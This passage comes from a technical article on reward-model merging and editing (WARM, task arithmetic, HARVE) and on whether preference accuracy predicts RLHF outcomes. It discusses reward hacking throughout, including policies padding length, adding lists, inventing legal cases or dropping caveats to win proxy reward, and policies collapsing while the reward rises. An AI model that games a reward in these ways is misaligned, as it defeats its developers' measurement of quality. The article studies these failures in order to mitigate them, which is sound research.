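More cautious ways of combining the scores generally made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the median, the lowest score and the mean minus the standard deviation, but the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. In the padding example, the lowest of the three models' bonuses is still 0.2, so taking the minimum also rewards longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where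 all the members may make the same extrapolation errors.

### Merging needs the similarity that ensembles should avoid

In these results, ensembles are more robust when their members have different pre-training, but weight averaging relies on linear mode connectivity, which requires shared pre-training. Ramé and colleagues note that this property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. They list the freedom to combine different architectures and pre-trainings as an advantage of prediction ensembles. WARM varies only what happens after pre-training, so every model keeps any flaw inherited from pre-training.

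A developer could use both methods by merging the models that share each pre-training run and then averaging the merged models' scores. The 25 reward models in each of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments would become five, so scoring an answer would mean running five models instead of 25. Neither study tested this, but Eisenstein and colleagues released their pre-trained checkpoints, so other researchers could. Combining the methods still wouldn't remove errors common to models from all five pre-training runs, such as the preference for lists.

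*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence on merging. It found that WARM did not prevent the amplification of a bias that all its reward models shared.

### Subtracting a flaw with task arithmetic

A negative coefficient can take the merged gap outside the range of the individual gaps. In the padding example, using only Models 1 and 2 with coefficients of 2.67 and −1.67 gives a bonus of zero:

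2.67 × 0.5 − 1.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0

The coefficients still add up to 1, so any judgement that the two models share equally keeps its full strength. But the squares of the coefficients add up to about 9.9, so the models' independent errors combine to give almost ten times the variance of a single model's errors. Subtracting one ordinary reward model from another is therefore a poor remedy for shared flaws when those flaws are of similar size in both models.

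Ilharco and colleagues instead subtract a task vector that represents the unwanted behaviour. They call this negation. They fine-tune a copy of the starting model to show the behaviour, calculate its weight changes τ, and move the starting model in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ₀ − λτ

They tested this on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, by fine-tuning a copy on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect on either measure, so the improvement came from the direction of the change. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

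Negation also made image classifiers forget particular tasks. For the largest model, average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change to the weights of similar size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, which suggests that the drop came from the size of the change rather than its direction.

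To apply negation to reward models, a developer could train a copy on pairs in which the longer answer always wins, then subtract its task vector from the merge:

θ(new) = θ(merged) − λ(θ(length) − θ₀)

If training on length adds 2.0 points per 100 words relative to θ₀, then λ = 0.25 should cancel the merged model's bonus of 0.5 in the linear approximation. A larger λ would penalise length, and a policy could exploit that by writing answers that are too short. Subtracting the length vector may also remove useful judgements, since longer answers are often more complete. Ilharco and colleagues tested language models and image classifiers, so the side effects on a reward model are unknown.

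### HARVE removes directions from the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, published in June 2026, subtract from the output head instead of the whole network. A reward model's final layer usually computes

r = w·h

where h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and w is the head's list of weights. HARVE changes w and leaves the rest of the network alone.

It starts from pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" answer, which looks similar but contains a deliberate flaw. For each kind of flaw, HARVE takes the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer. It averages the difference in h between the hacked and good answers and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that the head rewards. For a single flaw, the new head is

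w(new) = w − α(w·v)v

With several flaws, HARVE does the same for all the directions together and allows for any overlap between them.

For example, if w = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then w·v = 2. With α = 1, the new head is (0.8, −0.6), which gives no reward for moving along v. With α = 1.25, it is (0.5, −1.0), which subtracts 0.5 points for each unit along v. Liu and colleagues chose values of α from 1.10 to 2.50 for the eight reward models they tested, so the edited heads penalise the flawed directions instead of ignoring them. An optimiser might find a way to exploit the penalty.

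### A benchmark of matched flaws

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, for example by inventing a court case, omitting part of a legal test or removing a necessary caveat. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for longer answers explains few of the errors. The other 419 pairs come from the hard chat part of RewardBench.

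The eight reward models had between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. On the 967 test pairs, they scored the good answer above the hacked one 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. The rate was much lower for some flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of the pairs where the hacked answer had lost its caveats.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four legal flaws on which it did worst in the training pairs. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on the same flawed examples mixed with general preference data. The table averages the individual scores of the eight models. Liu and colleagues used the hard subset of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark of chat, code, mathematics and safety.

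| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned, five general pairs per flawed pair | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

According to the paper's table of results, HARVE improved accuracy on the targeted flaws by 24.0 points and on RM-Bench by 5.3 points, but in the text the gains are 21.1 and 2.4 points. According to the text, accuracy on the other flaws rose for all eight models, but in the table it fell for three of them, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Fine-tuning did slightly better than HARVE on the other flaws.

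Some losses in ordinary accuracy are larger than the averages show. On RM-Bench, one model's mathematics score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, although its chat score doubled to 64.3%. Another model's code score fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. On the RewardBench pairs in which a polished answer hides an error, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α, so the gain there may be somewhat overstated. They did not report results on its easier subsets, where a loss of ordinary accuracy might be more visible.

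Liu and colleagues measured only preference accuracy and did not train policies against the edited models or use them for best-of-N selection. GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked legal answers in both the training and the test pairs, so the directions may partly capture its way of rewriting text, which a policy trained by reinforcement learning might not share.

### Subtraction needs examples of the flaw

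Unlike merging, HARVE needs examples that show the flaw, though not many. Liu and colleagues used 157 training pairs in all, with an average of about nine for each direction and only three for some. But someone first has to know that the flaw exists and write a good and a flawed version of the same answer. Averaging can cancel errors that nobody has noticed, as long as the models don't share them.

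A developer could therefore merge the reward models first and then edit the result with HARVE, which works in the same way because the merged model still has an ordinary output head. After a trial run of reinforcement learning, the developer could read the policy's answers, look for new habits such as the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, and write matched pairs of answers with and without them. The developer could then use those pairs to find the direction to remove before the next run. Liu and colleagues did not test this on merged models, and a policy trained against the edited model might exploit a different flaw.

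## Whether better preference accuracy means less reward hacking

WARM's averaged reward models were barely more accurate than single ones, but the policies trained with them were clearly better. Most comparisons of merging methods report only accuracy, so a difference like this could go unnoticed. Accuracy's usefulness as a measure depends partly on whether the reward model will be used to select answers or to train a policy.

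### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels at random for each. Each model could then act as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. For each pair they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's answers. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

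(gold reward after optimising the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising the gold model − starting gold reward)

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The test is also mild, because the ten models differ only in random label noise and probably share their other biases.

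Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on these tests.

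Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a policy trained directly on the preference data with DPO reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored close to 60.3. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO, even if its benchmark score was high. They conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good reinforcement learning but "not sufficient".

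Their PPO results are weak evidence about reward hacking, though, because they report only the best checkpoint of each run. A policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same reported score as one that stayed at its peak.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that write out their judgments, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which score similarly on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies.

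High correlations across a broad set of models can also mislead when the models under comparison are similar. Suppose the correlation is r in the broad set, and the accuracies in a smaller set vary only u times as much. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the smaller set is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With u = 1/4, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.40 and one of 0.64 falls to 0.20. Merges of the same reward models usually differ in accuracy by only a few points, so their accuracy ranking is probably a poor predictor of which one trains the best policy.

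### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that reinforcement learning also depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy generates for one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared score gap between two such answers.

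If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's likely answers, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks those answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. With everything else equal, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

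They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the existing reward model ArmoRM as the gold judge. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy compressed the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
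|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For roughly the first two epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the unsqueezed gold scores. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These correlations come from at most seven reward models, including one built to be perfectly accurate and nearly flat, which helps make the second correlation negative. Razin and colleagues note that the sign can change with other models.

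When the runs continued, the gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so fast training did not guarantee robust training. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence, so accuracy still matters when policies are compared at equal KL.

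A second experiment, with four public reward models, shows the danger of high reward variance. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, and the highest reward variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

### How merging may change the spread

Razin and colleagues did not test merged reward models, so the effect of merging on reward variance is inferred here from the formulas. If six reward models' scores have the same variance on a policy's answers, and averaging the weights roughly averages the scores, the formula for partly shared errors also applies to the scores. The plain mean then has 92% of a single model's variance when any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and 58% when the correlation is 0.5. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.4 multiplies the average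 weight change of six models by 2.4. If this only rescales the scores, their variance becomes 5.76 times that of the plain mean, while preference accuracy stays the same. With the same learning rate and KL coefficient, policies trained on the two merges would probably learn at different speeds and move different distances from the starting policy.

Dividing the scores by a constant removes this particular difference. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change the trends they observed. They warn that rescaling also amplifies noise in the gradient.

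However, a constant cannot correct a spread that changes as the policy drifts. If the six models have a correlation of 0.9 on the starting policy's answers and 0.5 on a drifted policy's answers, the plain mean becomes flatter relative to a single model where the six disagree, so the policy gains less from moving further in that direction. Low variance may therefore protect the policy in some places and hinder it in others.

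Averaging can also help training. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models makes a flat reward less likely, since when one model gives different answers similar scores, the others can still separate them.

### Some ranking errors matter more than others

Two reward models can even agree on every ranking, have the same overall range of scores, and still push a policy towards different answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which each answer has a separate logit, the number that determines its probability. During training, an answer's logit changes at the rate

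probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%. Three merged reward models all score the poor answer 0 and the excellent one 1, but each gives the mediocre one a different score.

| Merge | Score of mediocre answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Push on mediocre answer | Push on excellent answer |
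|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | +0.186 | +0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 of 3 | +0.044 | +0.009 |
| C | 0 | 2 of 3 | −0.004 | +0.010 |

Merges A and B both have perfect accuracy, but A initially pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer 27 times as strongly as towards the excellent one, while B does so only about 5 times as strongly. Merge C fails to separate the mediocre answer from the poor one, but this error helps because only the excellent answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent one is rare enough at the start.

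They also show that errors on answers the policy almost never writes have little effect. But this is guaranteed only for a limited training time, and the answers must be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to cover longer training. So a merged reward model that overrates a rare kind of answer may look safe in a short run but fail in a longer one.

To use this in evaluation, Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure so that it ignores a ranking error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models on each of 13 reward models and compared the measures with the increase in gold reward. The new measure usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving more weight to pairs of likely answers did not consistently help.

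The evidence is mixed on whether the source of the test answers matters. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers written by the policy's own starting model instead of RewardBench's answers, the rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one, and those for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a worse one. A test of merged reward models for reinforcement learning should probably include many pairs of good answers, which are hard to tell apart.

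### Tests that look where the optimiser will look

Accuracy on random pairs barely reflects how well a reward model ranks its highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks answers well except in the top 1% of its scores, where it gets every comparison wrong. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from that region, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers almost always comes from that top 1%.

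*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an offline audit for this problem. It takes a fixed pool of answers of known quality and estimates how that quality relates to their rank under the reward model, especially near the top. The result can help decide how large N can safely be in best-of-N sampling. Because the audit uses only the reward model's ranking, stretching all the scores does not affect it, so it would suit comparing task arithmetic with the plain mean. It requires quality labels for the answers, and it concerns best-of-N, where the policy stays fixed.

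*CriticHack* (2026) predicts the direction of reward hacking in reinforcement learning before training, then checks the prediction in full training runs. Its reward model scores robots from images. The model's overall evaluation results did not show its errors on the cases that optimisation made more common.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) addresses a question close to the choice between merging methods: how a policy will change after a given edit to its reward model. The forecast uses the difference between the old and new scores on samples from the policy. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why this can work. If a policy is already optimal for the old reward, then for small edits

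change in average length ≈ covariance(length, new score − old score) / β

A developer who replaces a plain mean with a TIES merge could forecast how answer length will change. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, the differences between the two merges' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between length and score difference is 0.3, and β is 0.1, then answers should grow by 0.3 × 50 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 30 words. The developer could run the same calculation for lists, compliments or copied passages before training anything. It covers only the habits that someone thinks to measure, and a policy that stops well short of the optimum may change less than forecast.

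### Choosing settings by accuracy makes the scores too high

Accuracy figures for the more elaborate merges can also be too high. If a developer tries several settings for TIES or DARE and reports the best score on the same preference pairs used to choose the setting, that score is partly luck. The plain average has no settings to tune, so its score doesn't have this bias.

Suppose 12 settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the developer tests each on 400 pairs. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 percentage points. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the top setting should score about 64%, four points above its true accuracy.

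The errors are not independent in practice, because all the settings face the same pairs. Nearly every merge will get an easy pair right and a mislabelled one wrong. Such pairs raise or lower all the scores together and don't affect which setting wins. If p is the accuracy and d the share of pairs that one of two settings gets right and the other wrong, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

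and the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With d = 10%, ρ is 0.79 and the excess for 12 settings falls from 4.0 points to 1.8.

| Settings tried | Excess with independent errors | Excess when d = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Each added setting raises the expected excess by less than the one before. A TIES merge picked from 12 settings would therefore appear to beat an equally good plain mean by nearly two points, as much as many of the differences between merging methods. This bias may affect the scores of Khan and colleagues' best merges, but not the benchmark scores of Li and colleagues, who tuned on separate pairs.

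Picking the best of 12 merges is like best-of-N sampling with accuracy as the proxy. If the settings' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and d is 10%, about 44% of the winner's apparent lead over the average setting is real. Tuning is still worthwhile in that case, but the developer needs new pairs to measure the gain.

A similar bias can build up when many developers use one public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for their own reward models, which they had not tuned on either benchmark's results, than for other developers' models. They see this as a possible sign that other developers had fitted their models to the older benchmark.

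*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for language models acting as judges, uses 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 for development and the other 1,263 for testing. This leaves only 60 test cases on precise instructions, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 6.5 points. A developer would need a much larger set to compare merges on a single skill.
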